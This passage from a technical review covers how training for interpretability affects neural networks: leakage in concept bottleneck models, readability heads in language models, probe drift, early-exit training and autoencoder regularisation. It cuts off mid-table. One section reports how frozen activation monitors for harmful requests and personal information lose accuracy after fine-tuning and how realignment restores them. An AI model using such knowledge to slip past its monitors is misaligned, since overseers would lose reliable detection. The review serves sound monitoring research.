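In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, leakage is simple enough to calculate by hand. Each input comes from three independent random coordinates, the concepts are their signs, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive. Knowing one sign gives 0.19 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1. A neuron that encoded both its own sign and one other would give 0.5 bits, and the extra 0.31 bits would be task leakage. If the other sign were also on the concept list, the neuron would have a full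 bit of interconcept leakage too.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested models on a task that depends on three signs, but left the third off the list of named concepts. Someone who knows only the other two can get 75 per cent of the answers right, because when those two differ the answer depends on the third. The joint models exceeded 90 per cent except at high λ, and each neuron partly predicted the missing sign. Adding a spare neuron for the missing sign didn't help, because the neuron didn't reliably learn it.

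Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the definitions into scores between 0 and 1. For task leakage, the score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat c_i; Y) - I(c_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the answer. Their interconcept score similarly compares how much two neurons reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do. Both scores came out near zero for models with hard concepts and independent training, whereas an older leakage measure did not.

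The scores reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't show. On a set of computer-drawn shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer almost perfectly. Replacing all the predicted concepts with true ones left the first model's accuracy intact and cut the second's by about 67 percentage points. Across eight sets of models, the correlation between task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

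Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a floor above zero in each type of model. This floor was higher for logits than for probabilities. Raising λ past about 10 could push leakage well above the floor again or stop the model from learning the task. On one dataset, only three of five training runs reached 90 per cent accuracy at such settings. So λ has a best range, and a developer has to measure leakage to find it.

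Choosing a better λ doesn't remove two other causes of leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that the task needed, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. At low λ, the models leaked enough to keep their original accuracy. Leakage also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the models had a label predictor too simple for the task, because the encoder took over part of the predictor's work. Linear predictors are popular because people can read their weights, but using one can make the encoder less trustworthy.

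The subtraction in these scores can hide a leak, because a neuron that predicts its concept badly loses information about the answer, and this loss can offset the leaked information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this problem by defining leakage as *I*(*Y*; *ĉ* | *c*), the information that soft concepts add about the answer once the hard ones are known. They first grow a decision tree on true hard concepts, then let soft scores split its final groups. Where a soft score can split a group that the hard concepts couldn't, the predictor is using leaked information, and the tree shows which cases are affected.

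### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the concept loss. The loss rewards each component *z*ⱼ of the bottleneck for containing all the information about its concept (being "sufficient"), but not for excluding other information (being "minimal"). *z*ⱼ could even encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss, as long as the concept could be read from it.

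Their remedy is to add a penalty on *I*(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), the information a component holds about the image beyond its concept. This can't be computed directly, so they have a small extra function predict the component from the concept and penalise the mismatch:

$$\gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\left(p(z_j \mid x) \,\|\, q(z_j \mid c_j)\right)$$

The divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It reduces to a squared distance for the bell-shaped distributions that Almudévar and colleagues use. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training therefore pulls every X-ray with a spur toward the same value. The model also adds random noise to each component, which blurs the small differences that remain.

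To measure the remaining leakage, they left some facts about each image off the concept list and trained separate classifiers to recover them. The leakage columns below give the average share of uncertainty about these facts that the bottleneck removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. "Strict" is the highest penalty weight they tried.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strict |
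|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (drawn shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by half a point at most. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower task accuracy as a failure, because the listed concepts in the first two datasets provide very little information about the answer, so a model that relied on them alone should do badly. The ordinary bottleneck also kept information irrelevant to the task. On the drawn shapes, it removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about orientation, and adding the penalty reduced this to zero at every weight.

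The penalty achieved much less on real photographs, barely reducing leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult for such varied images. Their measure can also miss the most important leak, that of the answer itself. With the mildest penalty on the drawn shapes, leakage of the unlisted facts fell to 2.5 per cent, but task accuracy was still 100 per cent. Models that passed on only hard concepts scored 29.7 per cent, so the penalised models must still have been passing on the answer.

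Penalties made interventions more reliable. In ordinary bottlenecks, overwriting many concepts could increase the error. Penalised models improved more steadily, and mild or medium penalties gave the best results when people corrected some but not all of the concepts. A plausible reason is that an intervention inserts the value that training had been pulling the component toward. On the animal data, where there was little leakage even without a penalty, all the methods responded to interventions about equally well.

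### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Few real tasks come with a complete list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage must be inaccurate, because the answer depends on things the concepts leave out. On this view, developers should control where the extra information goes rather than try to eliminate it.

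The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part that an intervention overwrites, *C̄*ᵢ, and a remainder, *R*ᵢ, with *R* standing for all the remainders together. Then the conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. The remainder should supply whatever the concepts lack, and what a concept contributes to the answer should sit in the part that people can overwrite.

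To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second copy of the task loss, computed after overwriting every concept with its true value. If the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The data fix the first term, so reducing the loss means increasing the information the remainder carries about the answer. This meets only the first condition. The loss would be just as low if the remainder encoded the bird's species directly, and then the named concepts would contribute nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that training tends to find simple solutions, and that a network given the true concepts gains nothing by encoding them again elsewhere. The case for benign leakage depends heavily on this hypothesis.

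The main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independent bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A hybrid model with 22 concept neurons and 500 unnamed ones reached 73.3 per cent when trained with the added loss, and its concept predictions were almost as good as the independent bottleneck's. Correcting its concept predictions raised its accuracy further, which didn't happen in the same design without the added loss.

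Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five largest weights for each species to see which neurons the two models relied on. On average, the lists shared 4.31 entries. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starts shared 4.45, while the hybrid without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. So the hybrid with the added loss seems to use its named concepts in much the same way as the independent model. But comparing the top five leaves out the smaller weights, and 500 of those can add up to a lot. The unnamed neurons must account for much of the 26-point gain, and the concepts don't explain that part of the model's reasoning.

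In a further experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga dropped the concept loss and instead overwrote 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary network with the true attributes during training. Interventions on the finished network worked. Learning to use the concepts had also made the neurons partly readable. For a pair of birds, one with an attribute and one without, the corresponding neuron's value ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

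This result also shows why successful interventions are a less independent test than they seem, since the added loss directly trains the network to respond well when someone overwrites its concepts. Parisini and colleagues found a related problem in concept embedding models, which compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and let an intervention choose between them. Both vectors come from the image, so a network trained with interventions can put better information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth. Correcting a concept then raises accuracy partly through leakage. They detected this on the bird dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others. The hybrid model doesn't have this weakness, because an intervention there inserts only a zero or one.

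Despite their titles, both papers accept that an incomplete list of concepts forces a choice between accuracy and purity. The more useful question is where the extra information sits. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If information about the spread leaks into the tumour-grade neuron, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases that information, whereas keeping it in separate neurons preserves it.

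Espinosa Zarlenga's results fit this. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, the added loss made joint bottlenecks without spare neurons more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy dropped when people began correcting concepts, because each correction destroyed leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a component to hold whatever the concepts miss while keeping the named components minimal. This would be a hybrid model with their penalty, and it looks like the best available design for anyone who wants to correct a model, though it would not satisfy someone who needs to know everything an answer depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not resolve the concern that leaked information can include accidental patterns that fail on new data.

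### Changed computation or relabelled features?

Some bottlenecks do little more than attach concept names to features that the network would have passed along anyway. Mahinpei and colleagues show this with points on a plane that belong to three concepts. A predictor given the true concept labels is right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for one given the original coordinates and 95.9 per cent for one given the outputs of a sequential encoder. When they plotted those outputs, they found that the encoder had distorted the plane only slightly, so the predictor was solving almost the original problem with inputs named after concepts. The parity result has the same cause, and so, at least in part, do the results from the one-concept knee models.

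With the minimality penalty, accuracy on the simple objects falls from 99.9 per cent to 24.9, so the network can no longer be reaching its answers in the same way. This change came from the penalty, because predicting the concepts still allowed the network to use its old method.

The best evidence that concept prediction alone can change a network's computation is an experiment by Koh and colleagues, who cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, so the background predicted the species. At test time, they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint bottleneck and about the same for the other two bottleneck models. Since the networks responded differently to the same change in the input, they must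 have been relying on different features. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing attributes. Birds with "black wings", for example, appear against many backgrounds, so no single background predicts that attribute.

The bottlenecks still misidentified nearly half of the birds. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection. An attribute that belonged to only one species would have been as closely tied to the background as the species itself.

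## Does making facts readable in a hidden layer change what a language model stores?

In a concept bottleneck, the answer has to depend on the named concepts. RECAP, Dingeto's method for language models, puts its heads on a side branch, so the later layers don't have to use what the heads read. It therefore tests what a readability loss does when the network can produce its answer without using the readable content.

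The heads all read the same layer, and training minimises the ordinary loss for predicting the next word plus *w* times the heads' loss.

### Stories, marketplaces and Pythia

Dingeto first trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on 120,000 template stories. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all drawn from fixed lists of 8 to 20 words, so the true facts were always known. The heads read layer four at one point in the story, after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The name came up again later, so carrying it past this point was useful for predicting the rest of the story, while carrying the place or object was not. A second set of stories took place in a marketplace and had different word lists, two templates and a reading point that moved.

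In all five runs, fresh probes recovered every designated fact that had already appeared. In one of the control models, probes were confident about only 37 per cent of these facts. The loss on the text rose by only 0.001 nats, so the model gave the correct next word about 0.1 per cent less probability on average. Probes could not recover facts that came after the reading point, because the model had not yet seen them.

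The second experiment continued the pretraining of Pythia-160M, a public language model with 160 million parameters, on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. The heads read layer six and predicted whether each of *K* common content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which of these words, if any, was eight tokens back. A program can compute both answers from the text, so nobody had to label it by hand.

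The table gives the results for the first job. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a passage that contains the word higher than one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Designated words | Weight *w* | Presence loss | Rise in language loss (nats) | Fresh-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | plain | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.0 | plain | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
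| 64 | 0.1 | balanced | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 1.0 | balanced | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

For 64 words with the balanced loss, the average rise of 0.010 over three seeds has a 95 per cent interval from −0.015 to 0.034, so it may be zero. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15 to 22 per cent, which is a lot for a language model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.) Some of this increase probably comes from the number of words, since 512 unrelated facts could take up most of a layer with 768 dimensions. Some probably also comes from the weight, which was ten times that of the 64-word runs where the language-model loss rose little. At the higher weight, 64 words with the plain loss had already raised the language-model loss by 0.064. These runs aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes.

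### The always-absent shortcut

The balanced loss stops the head from doing well in training by always answering "absent", as it did with the plain loss at 512 words. If a word occurs in one window out of a hundred, a head that starts out undecided has a log loss of 0.693 under the plain loss. Once it learns to predict a 1 per cent chance for every text, its loss drops to 0.056. The head has then removed 92 per cent of its loss without reading anything from the layer, and the remainder gives only a weak gradient for changing the language model.

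Dingeto fixed this by multiplying the loss on each positive case by the inverse of the word's frequency, up to a factor of 100. In the example, the one window with the word now counts about as much as the 99 without it. The best constant answer becomes 50 per cent, so the head can do better than guessing only if the layer helps it tell the windows apart. With this change, AUC for the 512 words rose to between 0.97 and 0.99.

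The shortcut also appears with a small vocabulary. With 64 words and the plain loss, presence was readable at *w* = 1.0, but at 0.3 and below the AUC was only 0.79 to 0.81, about the control's level. The other task, naming the word eight tokens back, held up much better. Even at *w* = 0.03, fresh probes named the word correctly 95 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent in the control, and the change in language loss was within noise. So a small weight can be enough if no constant answer achieves a low loss on the target.

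Other readability losses have the same weakness. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found that a penalty meant to push units towards a clear "on" or "off" could make them constant, and fixed this by requiring each unit to vary.

### Exposed, added or merely present?

Several of Dingeto's results bear on what changed inside the model.

Training made only the chosen words easier to read. In all eight supervised Pythia runs, words that the heads never predicted stayed at the control's level. In a test on the words ranked 64 to 128 by frequency, just outside the list of 64 supervised words, probes scored 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control. In the story models, supervising only some of the facts made the others harder to read, with probe scores falling from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. The drop looks like competition for space, but it came from a single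 seed and didn't recur in Pythia.

The readability also disappeared quickly when the heads did. Dingeto removed them and continued training on next-word prediction alone, fitting new probes at each checkpoint:

| Steps without heads | Presence AUC, RECAP | Presence AUC, control | Word eight tokens back, RECAP | Word eight tokens back, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 | 99% | 12% |
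| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 | 18% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 | 17% | 14% |

This run used a different collection of web text, but new text from the original collection gave nearly the same decline. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept most of the benefit, and accuracy on the word eight tokens back was 89 per cent.

The readable words faded within a few hundred steps of ordinary training. This suggests that the later layers didn't depend on them, because the next-word loss should have preserved them if they did. Overwriting the layer produced a change of only 0.003, which also suggests little dependence, but Dingeto reports this only among the paper's limitations, without describing the edit or giving a unit, so the fading is better evidence. Together, these results make "unused content" the most likely description of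 most of what RECAP added to Pythia, though they don't rule out some small use that a more targeted edit would find.

It is harder to tell whether training added the words to the layer or re-encoded words it already stored. A nonlinear probe of the control model could help, but Dingeto reports none. The study's only nonlinear reader was a head that reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, but it was trained together with the model, so it can't show what the control stored.

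*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested how well classifiers could identify certain relations in geometry problems, where guessing scores 0.125. Given a problem's raw numbers, a linear classifier scored 0.37 and a nonlinear one about 0.70. Linear probes on the hidden states of eight ordinary language models scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The relations were already recoverable from the input, and pretraining had put them into a linear form. Without the nonlinear classifier, the higher probe scores could have been mistaken for evidence that pretraining had added information.

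In Pythia's case, the design of transformers gives a partial answer. A transformer computes a separate state at every token, and attention gives each layer access to the states of earlier tokens. A recent word is therefore available to the model even if the current state doesn't contain it, so copying 64 such words into every state would have been of little use in the control. RECAP plausibly added information to the single state that the probe reads, but in the model as a whole it more likely duplicated information that was already available.

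Facts that the model doesn't use can still help someone check claims about them. Dingeto trained natural-language autoencoders on both Pythia models and compared the words in their descriptions with the actual text. About 44 per cent of the words were true for the RECAP model and 6 per cent for the control. A fresh probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96 on the RECAP model and 0.82 on the control. When an adversary replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the autoencoder's score, the probe's AUC was still 0.95 on the RECAP model but fell to 0.51 on the control.

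The descriptions were much less accurate than the probe. At the same recall, about 80 per cent of the words the probe picked out were correct, compared with 44 to 63 per cent of those in the descriptions. Using a larger model to write the descriptions, rewarding truth directly and making several other changes did not close the gap. Content that a linear probe can read easily may still be hard for a language model to put into words.

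### Why a fixed probe goes stale

A probe fitted halfway through training may stop working even when the information remains. In Dingeto's story models, the probes' accuracy fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. The probes also failed when applied to a model trained from a different random start.

This can happen because training can rotate or stretch hidden states without changing the output. Suppose a probe computes *u* · *h*, and further training changes the state from *h* to *Qh* while the later weights adjust to compensate. The network's answers stay the same, so the next-word prediction loss does not penalize the change. But the probe now computes *u* · *Qh*, which can be quite unrelated to the fact it was fitted to read.

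To repair the probe, Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted an affine map, a matrix and an offset that turn new states into approximations of the old ones:

$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + b$$

The old probe then reads the mapped state. Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of states and no labels, and the map restored performance in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it required also stretching the space along 16 to 64 directions, while stretching it along one to four did almost nothing. So the drift was more than a rotation, but it did not rearrange the entire space.

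Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much the same in two larger models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes flagged content such as harmful requests and personal information, and Duan froze them before updating the models. Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision and is meant to preserve the function the model computes. It reduced the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning, which is meant to change that function, did so in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method.

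Across all the updates, 57 per cent of the probes for personal information had a drop this large, compared with 8 per cent of those that distinguished requests a model should refuse from safe ones that looked dangerous. Some of the updates had trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may have made the personal information probes especially prone to large drops.

In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance, so the information had mostly survived. In a further test, affine-style realignment without labels repaired all 111 stale cases. Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70, which is a fairly low bar, but the personal-information probes recovered almost completely. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of states made performance worse, so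 the success didn't come simply from adding a flexible map.

Staleness is a different problem from the fading that followed the removal of RECAP's heads. Fresh probes succeeded in the drift experiments but increasingly failed after the heads were removed. If even a well-fitted fresh linear probe can't recover a fact, no affine map can make an old probe work again, because an old linear probe applied after an affine map is itself a linear probe of the new state. RECAP's heads avoid staleness during training because they change along with the model, but an outside monitor would still need refitting or realignment.

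### Facts that the task needs

RECAP used facts that a next-word predictor could look up anyway. The results are quite different when the task depends on the supervised facts.

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. The input gave the colours of the scrambled cube and the moves so far, but not the cube's state after each move, so the model had to work that out. Under joint training, extra linear heads on the final layer predicted the colour of every square after each move. The total loss was an equally weighted sum of the move loss and the colour loss.

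Linear probes recovered the cube's current state more accurately from the supervised models than from models trained only on moves. On the full-size cube, the jointly trained models also solved more of the test scrambles, averaging 25.7 per cent over five seeds, compared with 14.7 per cent for the control models. Both groups were trained on the same scrambles and solutions.

To test whether the models used the readable state, Gupta and colleagues replaced the encoded cube with a different one and checked whether the next move suited the replacement. It did so more often in the supervised models. However, the edits relied on each model's own probes, and the control's probes were less accurate. An edit to the control might therefore have failed because it missed the real representation, rather than because the model didn't use that representation. Still, the more successful edits and higher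 accuracy together make it much more plausible here than in Pythia that supervision changed the model's computation.

In another version, Gupta and colleagues first trained models to predict colours on sequences of random moves, then discarded the heads and trained only on solving moves. The cube remained more readable than in the control, and the models solved 23.5 per cent of the scrambles. In RECAP, by contrast, Pythia's layer six did not keep the 64 recent words after the heads were removed. A model needs the state of the cube to predict the next move, which would explain why that information survived, but it apparently doesn't need those 64 words in layer six to predict the next word.

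Making useful facts readable can make other facts easier to read too. In *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one moment to the next, to predict distance readings in the game Flappy Bird. An added loss rewarded accurate linear readout of the bird's height, speed and angle from the hidden state. The networks predicted the readings better as the weight on this loss rose, even up to 64, and the improvement was roughly the same as from doubling the network's size. Some features not included in the added loss also became more decodable than in an untrained network, which didn't happen when networks were trained without that loss.

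One explanation for the general improvement is that a network has to represent other parts of the scene to track the bird's motion well. But the extra loss also stabilised training, which may account for part of the improvement. Among the larger networks, 62.5 per cent of those trained with the extra loss finished without diverging, against 10 per cent of the controls.

An earlier study of text suggests that the effect depends on which facts the model is trained to describe. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of a text adventure while training a second output to describe the state of the game from the same encoded text. Without state descriptions, 79.4 per cent of the model's generated actions were possible in the game. The figure was 78.0 per cent when the descriptions covered the whole house, including rooms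 the player hadn't seen, and 81.5 per cent when they covered only facts that were both known and relevant to the next action.

These differences are about the size of the standard errors, so they are weak evidence for the ordering at best. The same method did better on judging whether short stories were physically plausible, raising accuracy from 36.5 to 43.6 per cent. Li, Nye and Andreas didn't probe the hidden states, so it's unclear whether the encoder stored more about the situation or just learned the task better.

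Training a network to make a relevant fact readable adds little if the network already represents that fact. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained agents in environments whose rules depended on a hidden state. An extra loss on that state did almost nothing where agents learned to track it from reward alone, and helped more where the learning method was weak or the environment was complex. A readability loss is therefore most likely to change the computation when the task needs a fact that the network doesn't learn through ordinary training.

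### Training middle layers to give the answer

In early-exit training, the middle layers learn to predict the model's final answer instead of some separate fact. Engineers use it to save time, since a model that can predict an easy word at layer 16 needn't run layers 17 to 32. It is also a decodability objective, because it trains the middle layers' states to be readable by the model's own output head, the last step that turns a state into probabilities for the next word.

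Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, apply one shared output head *g* to every layer and minimise a weighted sum of the resulting losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} e_l \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(g(h_l), y\big), \qquad \sum_l e_l = 1$$

Here *y* is the correct next word, and the weights *e*<sub>l</sub> grow with depth because later layers can predict that word more easily. Training every layer this way at every step was slower and made the final layer less accurate. Elhoushi and colleagues therefore trained the layers this way in turn, or included more of them gradually. They also skipped layers at random during training.

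They trained Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers, on another 52 billion tokens with this method. The rows below perplexity show the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Layer 16, original | Layer 16, LayerSkip | Layer 32, original | Layer 32, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 31.5% | 43.8% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
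| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 0.6% | 11.8% | 58.5% | 56.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 43.1% |

Layer 16 went from producing nonsense to predicting ordinary text fairly well, while the final layer barely changed on the same text. Some of the improvement is probably re-encoding. The original head was never trained to read layer 16, so its states could have held a good prediction in a form the head couldn't use.

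*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compared two output heads at block 15 of another ordinary model, Mistral 7B. The original head picked the same next word as the full model 5.5 per cent of the time, while a new head trained for that block did so 30.2 per cent of the time. The information behind the extra matches was already in the block. The new head still differed from the full model on most words, which suggests that much of the computation hadn't happened yet, though a nonlinear head might have found more.

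The quiz scores fit this mixed picture. Even after LayerSkip training, the model answered far fewer questions correctly from layer 16 than from layer 32, so the objective hadn't moved all of the model's abilities into its lower half. It came closer on a narrower task, turning requests into structured commands. A 24-layer model fine-tuned in the ordinary way produced no correct commands when stopped early, while one trained with LayerSkip got 77 per cent right at layer 12. Accuracy at the final layer fell by 3 per cent. Some of the work may have moved into earlier layers, but Elhoushi and colleagues didn't train a new head on the ordinary model's layer 12, so they can't say how much of that work the model was already doing by then.

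The side effects are also hard to attribute. Elhoushi and colleagues compared the retrained Llama 2 with the original model, not with a copy given the same extra training without the exit loss, so the small fall on exam questions could come from the new data or the skipped layers rather than the exit loss. Llama 3 8B's score on the same exam fell further, from 66.5 to 60.5 per cent. Its middle layer started with a perplexity of about 110,000, and they suspect that such an unreadable layer was harder to make readable without disturbing the final one.

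Ordinary training seems to create this difficulty gradually. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia models through pretraining and found that, early on, the hidden states contained information that the output head did not yet use. Probes could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. The output head from step 1,000 also predicted words from the step-256 states 1.50 nats better than the step-256 head did.

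As pretraining continues, a model's middle layers become less suited to the output head. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that Pythia's middle-layer states grew less similar to those of its final layer, and that training models to follow instructions or to reason made early exit even less reliable. An early-exit loss counteracts this specialisation, so the middle layers of a model trained with one are a poor guide to how an ordinary model divides work between layers.

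## What happens when a network is trained together with an autoencoder?

Training a network together with an autoencoder favours any state that the autoencoder can reconstruct. Unlike a concept label or a readout head, the autoencoder doesn't specify which facts a layer should keep readable, so the network can lower the reconstruction error either by arranging its information more neatly or by discarding some of it.

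### Sparse autoencoders at every layer

Researchers usually fit an SAE to a finished, frozen model. In SAE regularisation they train the two together, and the SAE's losses change the model's weights too:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\lambda_i \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct},i}}{\|X_i\|} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity},i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, *X*ᵢ stands for the activations that the *i*-th SAE reads, and λᵢ is that SAE's regularisation coefficient.

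Without the division by ‖*X*ᵢ‖, the model could lower the reconstruction error by shrinking its activations. Halving them all would cut a squared error to a quarter without making them any easier to describe. It would hardly affect the predictions, because transformers rescale their states before each block. Dividing by the size of the activations removes much of this incentive, but not all of it, since a squared error falls faster than the size does.

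The four-layer language model from the opening section had 64 dimensions and predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. During training, each of its SAEs had a target of about ten active features. The experimenters then set these SAEs aside and fitted new ones to both the regularised model and a control model. They did this for ten such pairs. New SAEs are a fairer test for the same reason that fresh probes are.

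The experimenters judged each new SAE by the number of features it used and by how much the prediction loss rose when its reconstructions replaced the model's activations. At most layers, the loss rose less in the regularised models than in the control for the same number of features. At layer three, the regularised models usually did better but occasionally did worse. They also did better when reconstructions replaced the activations at every layer at once. Without any reconstructions, their prediction loss was slightly lower than the control's.

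That last result may have more to do with the data than with the method. Shakespeare's works are a small dataset that the model easily overfits, and an extra penalty can reduce overfitting. A model trained on billions of words might not benefit. The experimenters also chose coefficients that would make the effect large, and didn't try smaller ones.

A better SAE score doesn't necessarily mean the model is easier to understand. The model could score well by merging several features into one SAE entry, which would make the entry harder to interpret. The experimenters saw no sign of this when they worked with the features, but they didn't measure it systematically.

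The scores also can't show whether information disappeared. The rise in loss reflects only information the model uses to predict the next character. If training had removed a fact that didn't help with that prediction, the SAE would have had less to reconstruct, and its score would have improved. Newly trained probes for known facts could detect whether any had been removed.

### What the reconstruction misses

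Dingeto ran that check on the small story models, using a related objective that pulled a hidden state towards its own reconstruction. Perplexity stayed the same, but probes could no longer read facts about the story that they had been able to read before. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, at every strength of the pull Dingeto tried and whatever the starting point.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the reconstruction keeps the part of a state *h* that lies in some subspace and drops the rest, and write *P* for the projection onto that subspace. The pull then minimises

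$$\|h - Ph\|^2 = \|(I-P)h\|^2$$

and a gradient step of size η changes the state to

$$h \leftarrow Ph + (1-2\eta)(I-P)h$$

The part of the state that the reconstruction captures doesn't change. With η = 0.05, the part it misses shrinks by a tenth at each step, leaving half a per cent after 50 steps. Real training changes weights instead of moving the state directly, and real reconstructions aren't exact projections, but the loss still favours shrinking the missed part. A linear probe can make up for some shrinking with larger coefficients, but it fails once the remaining signal is small compared with the other variation in the layer.

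The prediction loss counteracts this pressure only where prediction depends on the missing part. Predicting the rest of a story doesn't require the place or the object, which would explain why perplexity didn't change.

Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, not just rotated into directions the old probes couldn't read. The probes were linear, so some of it could have survived in a nonlinear form, and the paper gives no figures for how far accuracy fell. Dingeto compares the failure to a known problem in self-supervised learning, where a network trained to give matching representations to two versions of an image can end up giving every image the same representation. A constant state would likewise be easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Training with RECAP's heads doesn't push the network toward constant states, because the heads' targets come from the text.

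SAE regularisation does send this kind of gradient into the model. Its autoencoders have large dictionaries and keep learning alongside the model, so they may miss less and do less damage. But the Shakespeare experiment did not use probes to check for lost facts, and the model could have achieved its better scores either by organising its information more cleanly or by dropping some of it.

### Passing activations through discrete codes

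Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, blocked the pull on the activations. They started from pretrained transformers and inserted codebooks, typically with 10,000 vectors ("codes") each. Some models had one after every attention head, a unit that fetches information from earlier tokens, and others had one after every feedforward block, which processes each token separately. The program compares an activation *a* with every code by the angle between them, picks the *k* closest codes and passes on their sum, *C*(*a*), in place of *a*. The training loss is

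$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(C(a),\, \text{sg}(a)\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and sg is a stop-gradient. The second term can move the codes towards the activations but can't move the activations towards the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that this barrier was important for avoiding damage to the model's abilities.

The model still has to change, because its later layers receive only the codes from these places. Eight codes chosen from 10,000 carry at most 91 bits, while an activation with 1,024 dimensions stored at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits. The transformer's main pathway, which sums the outputs of all the blocks, has no codebook, so the restriction applies to what each unit contributes to that pathway.

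Tamkin and colleagues also froze the model and trained only the codes, to see how much of the result came from changing the model. They used children's stories, Wikipedia articles and artificial number sequences. The figures below, for codebooks on the attention heads, show the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly for the two kinds of text and the percentage of valid moves for the number sequences.

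| Data | No codes | Codes, whole model trained | Codes, model frozen |
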